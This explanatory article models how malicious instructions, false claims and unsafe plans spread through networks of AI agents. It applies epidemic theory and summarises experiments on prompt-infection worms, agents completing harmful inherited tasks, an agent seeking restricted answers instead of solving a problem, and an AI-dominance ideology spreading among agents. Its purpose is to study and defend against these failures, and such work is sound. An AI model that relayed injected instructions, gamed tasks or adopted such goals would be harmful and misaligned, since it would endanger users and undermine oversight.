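# Network topology, compartmentalization and firebreaks in multi-agent systems

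## How can a compromise spread from one AI agent to another?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on a task in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and plans again. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that read one another's output. One agent may search while another writes code and a third checks it, or a hundred copies of the same agent may each take a share of a large job. The system's network topology is the pattern of which agents read which others' output. It matters for safety because harmful messages can travel along the same links as useful ones. Epidemiologists already have mathematics for how far an infection spreads through a network of contacts. Compartmentalization means dividing the agents into clusters with many links within each and few between them. A firebreak is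 a gap in the network that stops an infection from spreading between clusters. It may be permanent or may open when somebody notices the infection.

### What a message does to its reader

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on its context, which is all the text in front of it at a given moment: the operator's instructions, the task, the results of earlier steps, and messages from other agents. When agent B reads a message from agent A, the text joins B's context and affects B's next step, although B's weights stay the same. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that such a message changes the basis on which the receiving model reasons, as well as passing on information, so small deviations can grow over many rounds.

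A compromise can spread between agents because they receive both commands and the material they work on as text. A clerk who opens a letter containing the words "transfer the money" knows that this is not an order from his employer. A language model usually distinguishes the two as well, but it sometimes mistakes material for a command. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

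A compromise can spread from agent to agent without changing any model's weights. One session of a model can act on harmful content while other sessions of the same model work normally. Starting a new session clears the context, but many agents now keep memory files and share documents, which remain after the session ends. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an assistant whose memory had just been wiped could pick up the same content again from a document still in circulation.

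A compromise can spread as a malicious instruction, a false claim or an unsafe plan. A malicious instruction is text from an attacker that an agent treats as an order, and it spreads if the agent also repeats it to others. A false claim contains no order, but an agent that believes a wrong figure builds on it, and agents further along may take the result as confirmation. An unsafe plan needs no attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets out to obtain the restricted answers to a problem instead of solving it. Other agents may then adopt the plan because it reaches them as work already under way. These differences matter for defence, because a filter that looks for commands will let a false claim through, and a fact-checker will pass an unsafe plan in which every factual statement is true.

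### Who can read whom

A communication graph represents agents as points, with an arrow from A to B if B can read what A writes. A compromise can spread only in the direction of the arrows, so an agent that only reads a shared log can be compromised by the agents that write to the log but cannot compromise them. An agent's degree is the number of links it has, and its fan-out is the number of agents it can send to. A hub is an agent or shared service with far more links than average.

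| Shape | How the links run | An agent system with that shape |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent writes only to the next | A document reader passes its notes to a strategist, who passes them to a summarizer, an editor and a writer |
| Tree | One agent at the top, a few below it, a few more below each of those | A supervisor splits a job among team leaders, each with its own workers |
| Ring | A chain whose last agent writes to the first | Each agent reviews its neighbour's draft, all the way round |
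| Star | One agent in the middle, the rest linked only to it | A coordinator hands out tasks to specialists and collects their reports |
| Complete graph | Every agent linked to every other | A six-agent coding team in which anyone can message anyone |
| Random regular graph | The same number of links for each agent, with random partners | A hundred agents, each exchanging drafts with four peers chosen by lot |
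| Graph with hubs | Few links for most agents, very many for a handful | Office assistants that share documents, some of which nearly everybody reads |
| Clustered graph | Dense groups with a few bridges, the links between clusters | Departments with their own agent teams, whose lead agents exchange a weekly report |

The chain, the coding team and the document-sharing assistants correspond to experiments described below; the other examples are illustrations. The shapes differ in how far apart their agents are. In a chain of 100 agents, a message needs 99 handoffs to travel from one end to the other, and a single agent that ignores it protects every agent after it. In a ring of 100 agents with two-way links, the longest trip is 50 handoffs. In a star it is two, through the centre. In a complete graph every agent is one handoff from every other, but this requires 4,950 links. In a conceptual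 paper, Bisconti and colleagues offer a proposition to test: dense connections speed up both coordination and contagion, while sparse ones limit spread but make it harder for the group to correct a mistake.

A diagram of the intended links may also be incomplete. The effective graph is the communication graph plus every unplanned channel, such as shared files, caches and services. Wu and colleagues found such a channel between supposedly separate test runs in public evaluation software. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a shared board, although their operators had meant to isolate them.

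### States of an agent, and the reproduction number

Epidemiologists sort a population into states and study how individuals move between them. Wu and colleagues apply four of these states to agents. A susceptible agent has a clean context. An exposed agent has received the harmful content but has not yet acted on it or repeated it. An infected agent acts on the content and can pass it on. A recovered agent has stopped, either because it corrected its own course or because an operator cut it off or reset it. The step from exposed to infected is adoption, which does not always happen, since an agent may read the content and ignore it.

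Compromise differs from a disease like measles in two ways. A reset agent can be infected again, whereas people who recover from measles are normally immune. An agent can also become infected without any source, by hitting on the unsafe plan itself, which Wu and colleagues call accidental mutation. If the chance of this is p per decision, the chance that it happens at least once in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. At one in 100,000 per decision, a fleet that makes 100,000 decisions has a 63% chance of producing at least one such agent. Real decisions are less independent, since agents share models and prompts and so tend to fail together. Making individual agents safer lowers the rate at which first cases appear, but does not by itself determine how many other agents each first case will infect.

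That second quantity is the reproduction number, R0: the average number of agents that one infected agent infects while nearly all the others are still clean. It is the number of contacts during the infectious period times the probability of adoption per contact,

R0 = (λ / γ) × q

where λ is the number of agents per hour to which an infected agent sends the content, γ is its hourly rate of recovery, so that 1/γ is the average time it stays infectious, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts what it receives. Suppose an infected agent writes to two others per hour, three hours pass before someone resets it, and 30% of recipients adopt the content. R0 is then 2 × 3 × 0.3 = 1.8. If the reset comes after one hour, R0 falls to 0.6, although the agents are exactly as gullible as before. Above 1, each generation of infections tends to be larger than the last; below 1, smaller.

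R0 is an average, and infected agents can differ widely in how many others they infect. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, and the busiest fifth caused 69% of all transmissions.

### The evidence that transmission occurs

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration, simulated populations of agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads both pictures and text. In each round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair sent the other a question and a picture from its memory. A harmful picture could pass only from questioner to answerer. In a population of 256 with one agent carrying a harmful picture at the start, about 94% had shown the harmful behaviour at least once by round 16 when conversations were short and uniform, and between 88% and 92% when they were more varied. In a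 population of one million, nearly all agents had shown it after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, the experimenters started that larger run with a single harmful picture already in the memories of 1,024 agents, about one in a thousand.

In this set-up, an infected agent is the questioner in half of its conversations, so it makes half a risky contact per round. R0 is therefore β / (2γ), where β is the chance of transmission and γ is the chance of recovery per round. Gu and colleagues derive the matching result that the infection dies out when β is no more than twice γ. Agents recovered when the picture dropped out of their limited memory. In one setting, reducing the memory from ten pictures to two cut the share of agents misbehaving in round 16 from 78% to 54%.

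Text-only attempts infected no agents in that environment, but they did succeed between agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI models of the same period. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) sent malicious instructions down chains of agents. In some runs each agent saw the full message history, which in effect links every agent directly to all later ones. In others it saw only part of what earlier agents had written. Success was about 20% lower with the partial history, because a single agent that failed to pass the instruction on could end the spread. Lee and Tiwari also built a simulated town whose inhabitants met in random pairs. The instruction had reached every inhabitant by turn 4.7 on average in a town of 10, turn 6.3 in a town of 20 and about turn 11 in a town of 50. Infecting five times as many inhabitants therefore took a little over twice as long, which is roughly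 what compounding growth would produce. When the agents' memory did not keep retrieving the instruction, the infection disappeared after three turns.

These results are dated, because the models are several generations old. Random pairing also helps an infection spread, since no agent stays out of reach for long, and the results concern only an attacker's content. The most direct evidence on how current models handle an unsafe plan comes from RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built at the Chinese company Tencent. Its 20 scenarios include a software release, a refund and a case of medical privacy. In each, the agent has tools for inspecting the situation, one tool that does harm and one that resolves the matter safely. Every model received each scenario in three forms: as a legitimate task, as a direct request to do the harmful thing, and as a half-finished job from an earlier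 agent that had already started on the harmful course. A log outside the agent's control recorded harm only if the agent itself carried out the prohibited action.

| Model | Harm on the normal task | Harm on direct request | Harm after inheriting the unsafe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

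GLM-5.3, in the last row, did no harm in four out of five direct requests, but it completed the same harmful tasks more than half the time when they arrived as work in progress. Qwen's results are weak evidence about inheritance, because the model did nearly everything it was told anyway and the two conditions differed by only one scenario in twenty. The team also tested a version of GPT-5.5 through a third party, in a slightly different format. Its harmful outcomes rose from 4 in 19 with direct requests to 10 in 19 with work in progress.

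These results are limited evidence of how compromise spreads. Each model ran each scenario only once per condition, and zero harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. A modified Qwen model wrote all the unsafe histories, which may not resemble what agents actually send one another. The absence of harm is also weak evidence of resistance. When DeepSeek received only part of a history, it did no harm in 60 runs, but 22 runs timed out, 38 ended unresolved, and the agent never corrected the problem. The main limitation is that the benchmark measured only a single handoff. It gives a rough idea of q, but it doesn't measure how many contacts an infected agent makes, how long it stays infectious, or whether the recipient would have passed the plan to a third agent. Wu and colleagues warn against inferring R0 from their harm rates.

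*Share-Borne AI Virus* does track harmful content as it spreads from one assistant to the next. Its simulated assistants each served one person, had private memories and could not message each other, so they were linked only by the documents their users exchanged. When a clean assistant opened a document, the document carried the harmful content in 18% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. Assistants that read such a document adopted the content in 69% of cases on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and in every case on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A lack of exposure therefore limited the spread more than resistance did, which is encouraging for efforts to contain infections by changing the links between assistants. In runs with 30 assistants, three of which received a harmful document at the start, the content reached 60% to 80% of them on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An assistant infected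 early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this figure fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out. These results are for a determined attacker who tuned the content to each model (using 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna) and had an outside server that the assistants could reach.

Much larger reproduction numbers are in circulation. *AgentWorm* (2026) puts R0 between 21 and 32, but this is a projection, and the assumptions do most of the work. Each agent has five active peers per cycle and only 5% of infected agents get cleaned up per cycle, so a typical infection lasts 20 cycles. If operators cleaned up half of the infected agents in each cycle, the same formula would give roughly 1.6 to 2.4. (A population of 30 could never have shown an average of 21, so the measured figures do not refute the projection either.)

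Beliefs and goals can spread as well. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, planted an ideology in one member of a six-agent coding team and checked at the end whether the others were advocating it in their memory files. The ideology often spread when the first agent could write to all five colleagues, but adoption was low when it could write to only one colleague, who could reach the rest. In a separate experiment, ideas survived chains of up to ten meetings even though the agents kept only their files, not their conversation, after each one. In some chains the message kept spreading while less and less of its original content remained. An ideology of AI dominance over humans took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly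 all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk to be "real but currently limited".

There is little documented evidence of spread outside such experiments. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that instructions that copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages had emerged during adversarial training of its models. The company observed no effect beyond simulated tool calls.

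## When does an infection grow, and when does it die out?

The simplest model of an infection is a branching process, which counts infected agents by generation. If the infection starts with one agent, generation n has R0ⁿ members on average. The model works well in the early phase, while nearly every agent that receives the harmful content is still uninfected, but it fails once infected agents mostly write to agents that are already infected.

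When R0 is below 1, the expected total number of infected agents, counting the first, is 1 + R0 + R0² + … = 1/(1 − R0). In the earlier example with a reset after one hour, R0 was 0.6, so the expected total is 2.5 agents. The total rises steeply as R0 approaches 1, reaching 10 agents at R0 = 0.9 and 100 at R0 = 0.99.

Above 1, growth is possible but far from certain. With the later reset, R0 was 1.8. Let x be the chance that an infected agent's whole line of descendants dies out. The next thing that happens to this agent is either its recovery, with probability 1/(1 + R0), or a new infection, with probability R0/(1 + R0). After a new infection there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability x². Hence

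x = 1/(1 + R0) + x² × R0/(1 + R0)

and the solution below 1 is x = 1/R0. At R0 = 1.8 that is 56%, so more than half of all first infections come to nothing. Two in a row do so 31% of the time, and an operator who has watched two infections fizzle has therefore learned little about whether R0 is below 1. If three agents are infected at the start, the chance that all three lines fail drops to 17%. For infections on a network, Liu and Van Mieghem (2016), in *Die-out Probability in SIS Epidemic Processes on Networks*, propose an approximate formula with similar ingredients: the strength of the infection, the number of agents infected at the start and one number that describes the graph.

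A fleet that mixes two models shows how that number, the spectral radius, works. Suppose every infected agent contacts four others before it recovers, three running the same model as itself and one running the other. Agents running model X adopt the content in 40% of contacts, and agents running model Y in 5%. An infected X agent then infects 1.25 others on average, and an infected Y agent 0.55. After a few generations about 95% of the infected agents run model X, so the infection grows by 22% per generation, even though the average of 1.25 and 0.55 is 0.9, which suggests that it will die out. Wu and colleagues model such fleets with a table of how many agents of each type one infected agent of each type infects. Multiplying the table by the current numbers of infected agents gives the next generation. After many repetitions the numbers change by the same factor every time, here 1.22. This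 factor is the table's spectral radius, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

### Agents that can be reinfected

On a fixed communication graph, every agent can count as a type of its own. Let β be the rate at which an infected agent infects each clean agent that reads it, γ the rate at which infected agents recover, and p_i the probability that agent i is infected. Recovered agents are immediately susceptible again, as after a plain reset. Van Mieghem and colleagues derived an equation for this case in 2009, which *Epidemic Spread in Human Networks* (2011) restates:

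dp_i/dt = β × (1 − p_i) × (sum of p_j over all agents j that i reads) − γ × p_i

The first term represents new infections, which can only occur in uninfected agents, and the second represents recovery. In this model, one infected source is enough to infect an agent. Content that agents adopt only after hearing it from several sources spreads differently.

At the start of an outbreak every p_i is small, so the factor 1 − p_i is close to 1 and drops out. Now look for a pattern of infection that keeps its proportions as it grows. In such a pattern, the sum over the agents that i reads must be the same multiple of p_i for every i. Call the multiple ρ. The equation becomes dp_i/dt = (βρ − γ) × p_i, and the infection grows if βρ exceeds γ, that is, if

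β/γ > 1/ρ

The largest possible ρ, which is the spectral radius of the link matrix, determines whether an infection grows or dies out. The link matrix has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. The ratio β/γ is the number of transmissions one link would carry during one infectious period if the receiving agent were always clean.

The spectral radius ρ is easy to calculate for simple graphs. If every agent has the same number of links and the same p, the sum over an agent's neighbours is the number of links times p, so ρ equals the number of links. In a star with 100 outer agents, suppose the centre's p is ten times that of each outer agent. The centre's neighbours then sum to 100 times an outer agent's p, which is ten times the centre's own p. Each outer agent's only neighbour is the centre, which has ten times its p. So ρ is 10, the square root of 100.

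| 101 agents, two-way links | Number of links | Spectral radius | Threshold for β/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 5,050 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Star | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Four links per agent | 202 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Ring | 101 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose β is 0.05 per hour and an infection lasts four hours on average, so β/γ is 0.2. By this estimate, the infection grows in the complete graph and the star and dies out in the other two. The star has one link fewer than the ring, but its threshold is a fifth of the ring's. This is because the star's centre infects many outer agents before it recovers, and any of them can then infect it again.

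The comparison assumes that each link carries the same amount of traffic in both graphs, so an agent in the complete graph sends out fifty times as much as an agent in the ring. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that if agents instead divide a fixed amount of traffic among their links, the mean-field threshold no longer depends on the graph's density.

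Recovery rates can differ as well. *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) gives a condition for that case. For this star, the infection dies out if 100β² is no more than the centre's recovery rate times that of an outer agent. Suppose the centre is a shared file that all 100 agents read and write. The file recovers only when somebody deletes the harmful text. If nobody does, its recovery rate is zero, and no transmission rate above zero meets the condition.

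### One-way links

In a pipeline where each agent reads only the one before it, the spectral radius is 0, and an infection dies out at any transmission rate. The first agent reads no other agent, so it stays clean once it recovers. The second then has no infected source, so it also stays clean once it recovers, and the same is true of each later agent in turn.

An infection in a one-way chain can still reach the last agent, even though the chain's spectral radius is 0. If each handoff passes the content on with probability 0.9, a chain of five agents carries it to the end 66% of the time. At 0.99 per handoff, a chain of 101 agents does so 37% of the time. A one-way tree also has spectral radius 0, and the damage can be larger. A tree with ten subordinates under each agent and three levels below the top has 1,111 agents. If 30% of recipients adopt what they receive, an infection at the top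 spreads to 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 others on average. For a job that runs once from top to bottom, the number of agents within reach is a better measure of the danger than the spectral radius.

If the first agent of a pipeline reads a log that the last one writes, that single return link turns the chain into a one-way ring. The ring has spectral radius 1, whatever its length, so an infection can circulate if β/γ exceeds 1. Designers who rely on one-way flow therefore have to check the effective graph for return links, which a shared cache may create.

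### Agents that recover for good

If an operator resets an infected agent and also adds a warning or filter that works, the agent becomes immune, and the infection must reach new agents to survive. Let T be the probability that an infected agent transmits the content over a given link before it recovers, and let k be an agent's degree, with all links running both ways.

The derivation depends on who sits at the end of a link. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, use the rule that a link picked at random leads to an agent with probability proportional to that agent's degree, simply because an agent with ten links is at the end of ten of them. An agent infected over a link has used up that link, since it leads back to the source, and has k − 1 others through which to infect new agents. Averaging k − 1 with weights proportional to k, and multiplying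 by T, gives

R0 = T × (mean of k² / mean of k − 1)

Suppose two large populations each have a mean of four links per agent and T = 0.15. In the first, every agent has exactly four links, so the mean of k² is 16 and R0 = 0.15 × (16/4 − 1) = 0.45. In the second, 90% of the agents have two links and 10% have 22, so the mean of k² is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 484 = 52 and R0 = 0.15 × (52/4 − 1) = 1.8. The infection dies out in the first population and can grow in the second, although the content, the agents and the mean number of links are the same.

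Early data would not show the difference. A first infected agent chosen at random has four links on average in either population and infects 0.6 others. The populations part ways one step later, because in the second one 55% of all link ends belong to the hubs, so that the infection finds them quickly. (Hence the appeal of immunizing hubs before anyone else.)

Even with an R0 of 1.8, most introductions can die out. If transmission over each link is independent of the others, the standard branching calculation gives an infection that starts in a random agent in the second population a 20% chance of causing a large outbreak. The chance is 79% if the first infected agent is a hub and 13% if it has two links. A large outbreak also infects about 79% of the hubs, 13% of the rest and 20% of the whole population.

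On a ring, the formula gives R0 = T, which cannot exceed 1. If agents recover for good, an infection on a long ring dies out however contagious it is, because one immune agent on each side stops it. But if agents can catch it again, the infection can persist on the same ring. The threshold therefore depends on whether operators only reset agents or also make them resistant.

### Networks with very large hubs

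In the second population no agent had more than 22 links. A scale-free network has no such cap. The share of members with k links falls off as 1/kᵃ, with the exponent a usually between 2 and 3. As the network grows, so do its largest hubs, and the mean of k² rises without limit while the mean of k stays about the same. For members that can be reinfected, the degree-based threshold for β/γ is the mean of k divided by the mean of k², so it falls towards zero as the network grows.

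Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani published this result in 2001, having started from a puzzle about computer viruses. Reports collected between February 1996 and March 2000 showed strains surviving for 6 to 14 months, at low levels, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Under the ordinary theory, each of these viruses would have had to be contagious to just the right degree, a hair above the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infections on scale-free networks of 1,000 to 8.5 million members with a mean of six links, infecting half of the members at the start. They found no threshold. The infected share shrank smoothly as the infection grew weaker, in line with a formula that they derived for weak infections:

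infected share ≈ 2 × e^(−1/(3β/γ))

The formula gives an infected share of 7% at β/γ = 0.1 and 0.25% at 0.05. At 0.02 it gives about one member in nine million, or none in a fleet of a thousand agents. So the threshold disappears in theory, but the weakest infections that survive in an enormous network infect only a tiny fraction of its members. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, the same two physicists report that the usual threshold returns when members with very high degree are exponentially rare.

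Van Mieghem (2014), in *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound*, points out that any finite network must also have a threshold above zero. The largest hub limits how high the mean-field threshold can be. A hub with k links is the centre of a star, so the spectral radius of the whole graph is at least the square root of k, and the mean-field threshold is at most 1 divided by that square root. Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2012), in *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks*, simulated networks whose largest degree was limited to roughly the square root of the number of members. On that rule, a fleet of 1,000 agents has a hub with about 32 links and a mean-field threshold of at most 0.18. A fleet of a million has a hub with 1,000 links, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.03, a reduction by a factor of less than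 six for a fleet a thousand times larger.

Ferreira and colleagues also compared the two formulas with their simulations. For exponents below 2.5, both were accurate in large networks. Between 2.5 and 3, the spectral formula correctly predicted how the threshold changed with network size, though its values were off by about 30%, while the degree-based formula became less accurate as networks grew. For a real system whose links are known, the spectral radius is the better guide because it uses the actual graph, while the degree-based formula uses only the nodes' degrees.

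### How far off the approximation is

Both formulas come from mean-field theory, which treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent. The equation for p_i therefore multiplies the chance that one agent is clean by the chance that its neighbour is infected. But an infected agent usually caught the content from a neighbour, which is probably still infected, so sending the content back to that neighbour causes no new infection.

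Van Mieghem's exact equation contains the probability that two linked agents are infected at once. Solving it exactly requires further equations for triples, quadruples and so on, up to 2¹⁰¹ of them for 101 agents. The equation subtracts this joint probability, so leaving it out can only overestimate the infection. Doing so produces the linear equation that gave 1/ρ, so the true threshold is never lower than 1/ρ. This also holds for one-way links and for agents that recover permanently. An operator who keeps β/γ below 1/ρ can rely on the infection dying out, provided the graph and the rates are right.

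Above 1/ρ the approximation is less reliable. The pair approximation is better because it treats each linked pair exactly and averages over the rest. For agents with k links each, it gives a threshold of 1/(k − 1), because one of the k links leads back to an agent that is already infected. *Fast-variable reduction to complex contagion unifies epidemic models* (2026) derives this threshold.

| Graph | Mean-field threshold | Pair approximation | Best numerical value |
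|---|---|---|---|
| Very long ring | 0.5 | 1 | 1.65 |
| Random graph, three links per agent | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| Random graph, ten links per agent | 0.1 | 0.11 | Close to 0.11 |
| Star with 100 outer agents | 0.1 | – | About 0.15 |

The values for the star and for ten links come from Ferreira and colleagues. The ring's value is derived from a result in *Cooperative behaviour in complex systems* (2009) for an endless line, where an infection persists if its total rate towards both neighbours exceeds 3.298 times the recovery rate, or 1.65 times per link. Mean-field theory is wrong there by a factor of more than three. The three-link row comes from *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (2025), in which Cantwell and Moore note that nobody has an exact solution even for a line.

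Cantwell and Moore improved on the pair approximation by tracking how long ago each member last recovered. A member that recovered recently is more likely to have infected neighbours, and so to be reinfected soon, than one that recovered long ago. When they tracked eight steps, their predictions for random graphs with three or four links per member were practically indistinguishable from simulations with 50,000 members. A two-step version gives a threshold of 0.34 for four links per member, compared with 0.25 from the mean-field approximation. For agents, this implies that resetting one in the middle of an infected group achieves little if its neighbours keep writing to it.

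The corrections don't change the order of the four 101-agent graphs, but they widen the gaps between them, because the mean-field approximation is very accurate for the complete graph and least accurate for the ring. Sparse graphs therefore resist an infection that an agent can catch from a single source better than mean-field theory predicts.

### Small teams

A threshold applies to large populations. In a finite group whose agents can be reinfected, every infection eventually ends, because by chance all agents will be clean at the same time. In a large group above the threshold, this takes so long that the infection is effectively permanent, but in a team of five it may happen within a few rounds.

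Chance also dominates when agents recover permanently. Suppose five agents all read one another and T = 0.3. The degree-based formula gives R0 = 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, just below the threshold of 1. The infection stays with the first agent in 24% of cases and reaches exactly two agents in 14%, three in 15%, four in 21% and all five in 26%. Raising T to 0.4 raises R0 to 1.2 and the chance that all five become infected to 49%, but the first agent still infects nobody in 13% of cases. These probabilities don't change abruptly as R0 passes 1, so T is more useful than any threshold in a team this small.

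The change from dying out to spreading is still gradual with 32 agents. Niu and colleagues simulated the spread of a false claim among agents that could also correct themselves. They ran each of 42 settings 500 times and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents had asserted the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs where their equivalent of R0 was 0.64, in 19.6% where it was 1.2 and in 58.4% where it was 2.4. When they held it at 1.2 and spread the same traffic over different numbers of links, the outbreak rate ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. The simulations used a mathematical process without language models, and they show that this number alone does not determine the chance of an outbreak, even when all its assumptions hold.

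### What a forecast assumes

*AgentWorm* projects that 95% to 97% of 40,000 agents end up infected. Its reproduction number of 21 to 32 is based on five contacts per agent and an assumed cleanup of 5% of infected agents per cycle. The projection represents the network only by the average number of contacts. It takes the success rate per contact from laboratory trials, where the rate was 40% for the most resistant model and 84% for the least resistant. If half of the infected agents are cleaned up per cycle, the projected share infected falls to between 37% and 58%. If agents also contact only one peer per cycle, the infection dies out.

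The assumption about contacts is the most doubtful. An agent that stays infected for 20 cycles, with five contacts in each, makes 100 contacts. If those are always with the same five peers, it can infect at most five agents. A ratio above 20 therefore requires the agent to keep meeting new partners, as it might in a busy public forum but not in a fixed team.

The prediction that the infection would grow at all is more robust. With five contacts and 5% cleanup, the success rate per contact would have to fall from 40% to about 1% for the formula to predict that the infection dies out. Conditions outside the laboratory would lower the success rate. According to *AgentWorm*, ordinary message traffic would dilute the harmful text, people might notice odd requests and step in, and some operators run stricter settings than the defaults. The paper predicts slower spread in practice but doesn't measure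 how much slower.

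## Does limiting how many agents each agent may contact slow the spread?

An operator can limit an agent's contacts in three ways. A recipient limit caps the agent's fan-out, the number of other agents it may ever write to. A rate limit caps how many new recipients it may write to per hour. A message budget caps how many messages it may send in total before the system halts it or someone inspects it. These limits affect the spread differently because R0 depends on how many contacts an infected agent makes during its whole infectious period.

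Under a rate limit of three new recipients per hour, with 40% of recipients adopting the content, an infected agent infects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 others per hour. R0 stays below 1 only if someone stops the agent within about 50 minutes on average. If the agent runs unattended for ten hours, R0 is 12. A total limit of two messages per agent, each to a single recipient, keeps R0 at 0.8 or less even if nobody stops the agent.

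A recipient limit also holds indefinitely, but repeated messages weaken it. Suppose each agent may write to only two others and sends each of them the harmful content five times. If every message has an independent 40% chance of success, each recipient adopts the content with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and R0 is 1.8. If each agent may write to only one other, R0 cannot exceed 1.

A rate limit that leaves R0 above 1 still delays the spread, often by more than the reduction in contacts suggests. Suppose infected agents recover after four hours on average, a recovery rate of 0.25 per hour. At three new recipients per hour, each infected agent causes 1.2 new infections per hour, so the expected number of infected agents grows at a rate of 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95 per hour and goes from one to 100 in about five hours. At one new recipient per hour, the rate is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and the same growth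 takes about 31 hours. Cutting contacts to a third makes the growth take more than six times as long because recoveries offset a much larger share of the new infections.

Agent software already includes limits that resemble a message budget. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits, which can each stop an agent stuck in a loop. *POIROT* (2026), a system in which agents vote on what caused a failure, allows each agent eight calls to its language model and then requires it to vote. A limit on calls limits exposure only if each call reaches few readers. Eight posts to a channel that 50 agents read produce 400 exposures. *POIROT* avoids this by showing each agent only the messages it sent or received.

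### Fixed traffic per link or per sender

Reducing an agent's recipients has little effect on early growth if the agent then writes more often to those that remain. Niu and colleagues work out two cases. In the first, every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, τ, during one infectious period. If each agent has k links and adopts the content with probability q per exposure, then

R0 = q × τ × k

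and halving the number of links halves R0. In the second case, each sender has a fixed budget of b exposures, which it divides equally among its recipients. Each link then carries b/k, and

R0 = q × (b/k) × k = q × b

so the number of links cancels out. The result also holds when agents have different numbers of links. However many recipients an infected agent has, their shares add up to b, so it causes q × b new infections on average while nearly everyone is clean. In matrix terms, the shares in each sender's column sum to 1, which makes the spectral radius 1 for any graph. The proof requires that every agent has at least one recipient and that all agents are equally likely to adopt the content. Under these conditions, a star has the same first-order threshold as a ring.

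A recipient limit lowers R0 in a system built on shared channels, because every additional reader of a channel receives the full text without the sender having to send it again. The limit does little to slow early growth where agents already have a strict budget for direct messages, since the budget already restricts how many they can send.

Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations of 32 agents with 8 to 30 links each, under both fixed exposure per link and a fixed budget. With fixed exposure per link and an adoption probability of two thirds, the share of runs with an outbreak rose from 26.6% at 16 links to 58.4% at 30. With a fixed budget, the outbreak rate still varied with density. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the start of an infection. Later, some messages go to agents that have already received the claim, and how many depends on the graph.

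They also tested the first case with six instances of the language model grok-4.3 on 36 fictional questions with two possible answers each. Every instance had a private source that gave the right answer, with a displayed reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The experimenters planted the wrong answer in one instance, and its neighbours received that answer with a displayed reliability of 0.80. They followed 12 of the questions until the wrong answer stopped spreading.

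| Links per agent | Mean first-generation infections | Adoption per exposure | Share of the other five agents ever infected (12 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.667 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 (complete graph) | 1.667 | 1/3 | 33% |

Grok-4.3 followed the displayed reliability ratings in all 420 decisions. It adopted the wrong answer when its own source was rated 0.74 or 0.78, was unsure at 0.80, and kept the right answer at 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90. Two of the six ratings are below 0.80, so the design fixed adoption at one third, and the first-generation figures are 2, 4 and 5, each divided by 3. The experiment confirms that more links produce more infections by creating more exposures, but it does not measure how readily grok-4.3 would adopt another agent's false claim without the ratings.

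The last column better shows the effect of limiting contacts. In the complete graph, every agent hears the wrong answer at once, so 33% is the most that the rule allows. With four links per agent, the wrong answer still reached everyone who could adopt it, and removing one link from each agent did not reduce the final spread. In the ring, resistant agents sometimes kept the wrong answer from reaching the susceptible agents behind them.

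### Throttles on computer worms

Engineers have tried contact limits against computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed limiting the rate at which a computer may connect to new machines. An infected machine tries to reach as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and tends to return to machines it contacted recently. This limit should therefore slow the worm without disrupting ordinary traffic.

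Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version built at Hewlett-Packard. It let a computer connect freely to the five machines it had contacted most recently. Requests to any other machine went into a queue, and the program released one per second. If the queue reached 100 requests, the program blocked all further connections.

This cut-off stopped fast worms. Nimda, a real worm, filled the queue in a quarter of a second, after only one connection had got through. A test worm that tried 20 connections per second was stopped after about five seconds, by which time it had made five connections. But a worm that tries slightly less than one new connection per second never fills the queue, and can make almost 86,400 contacts a day.

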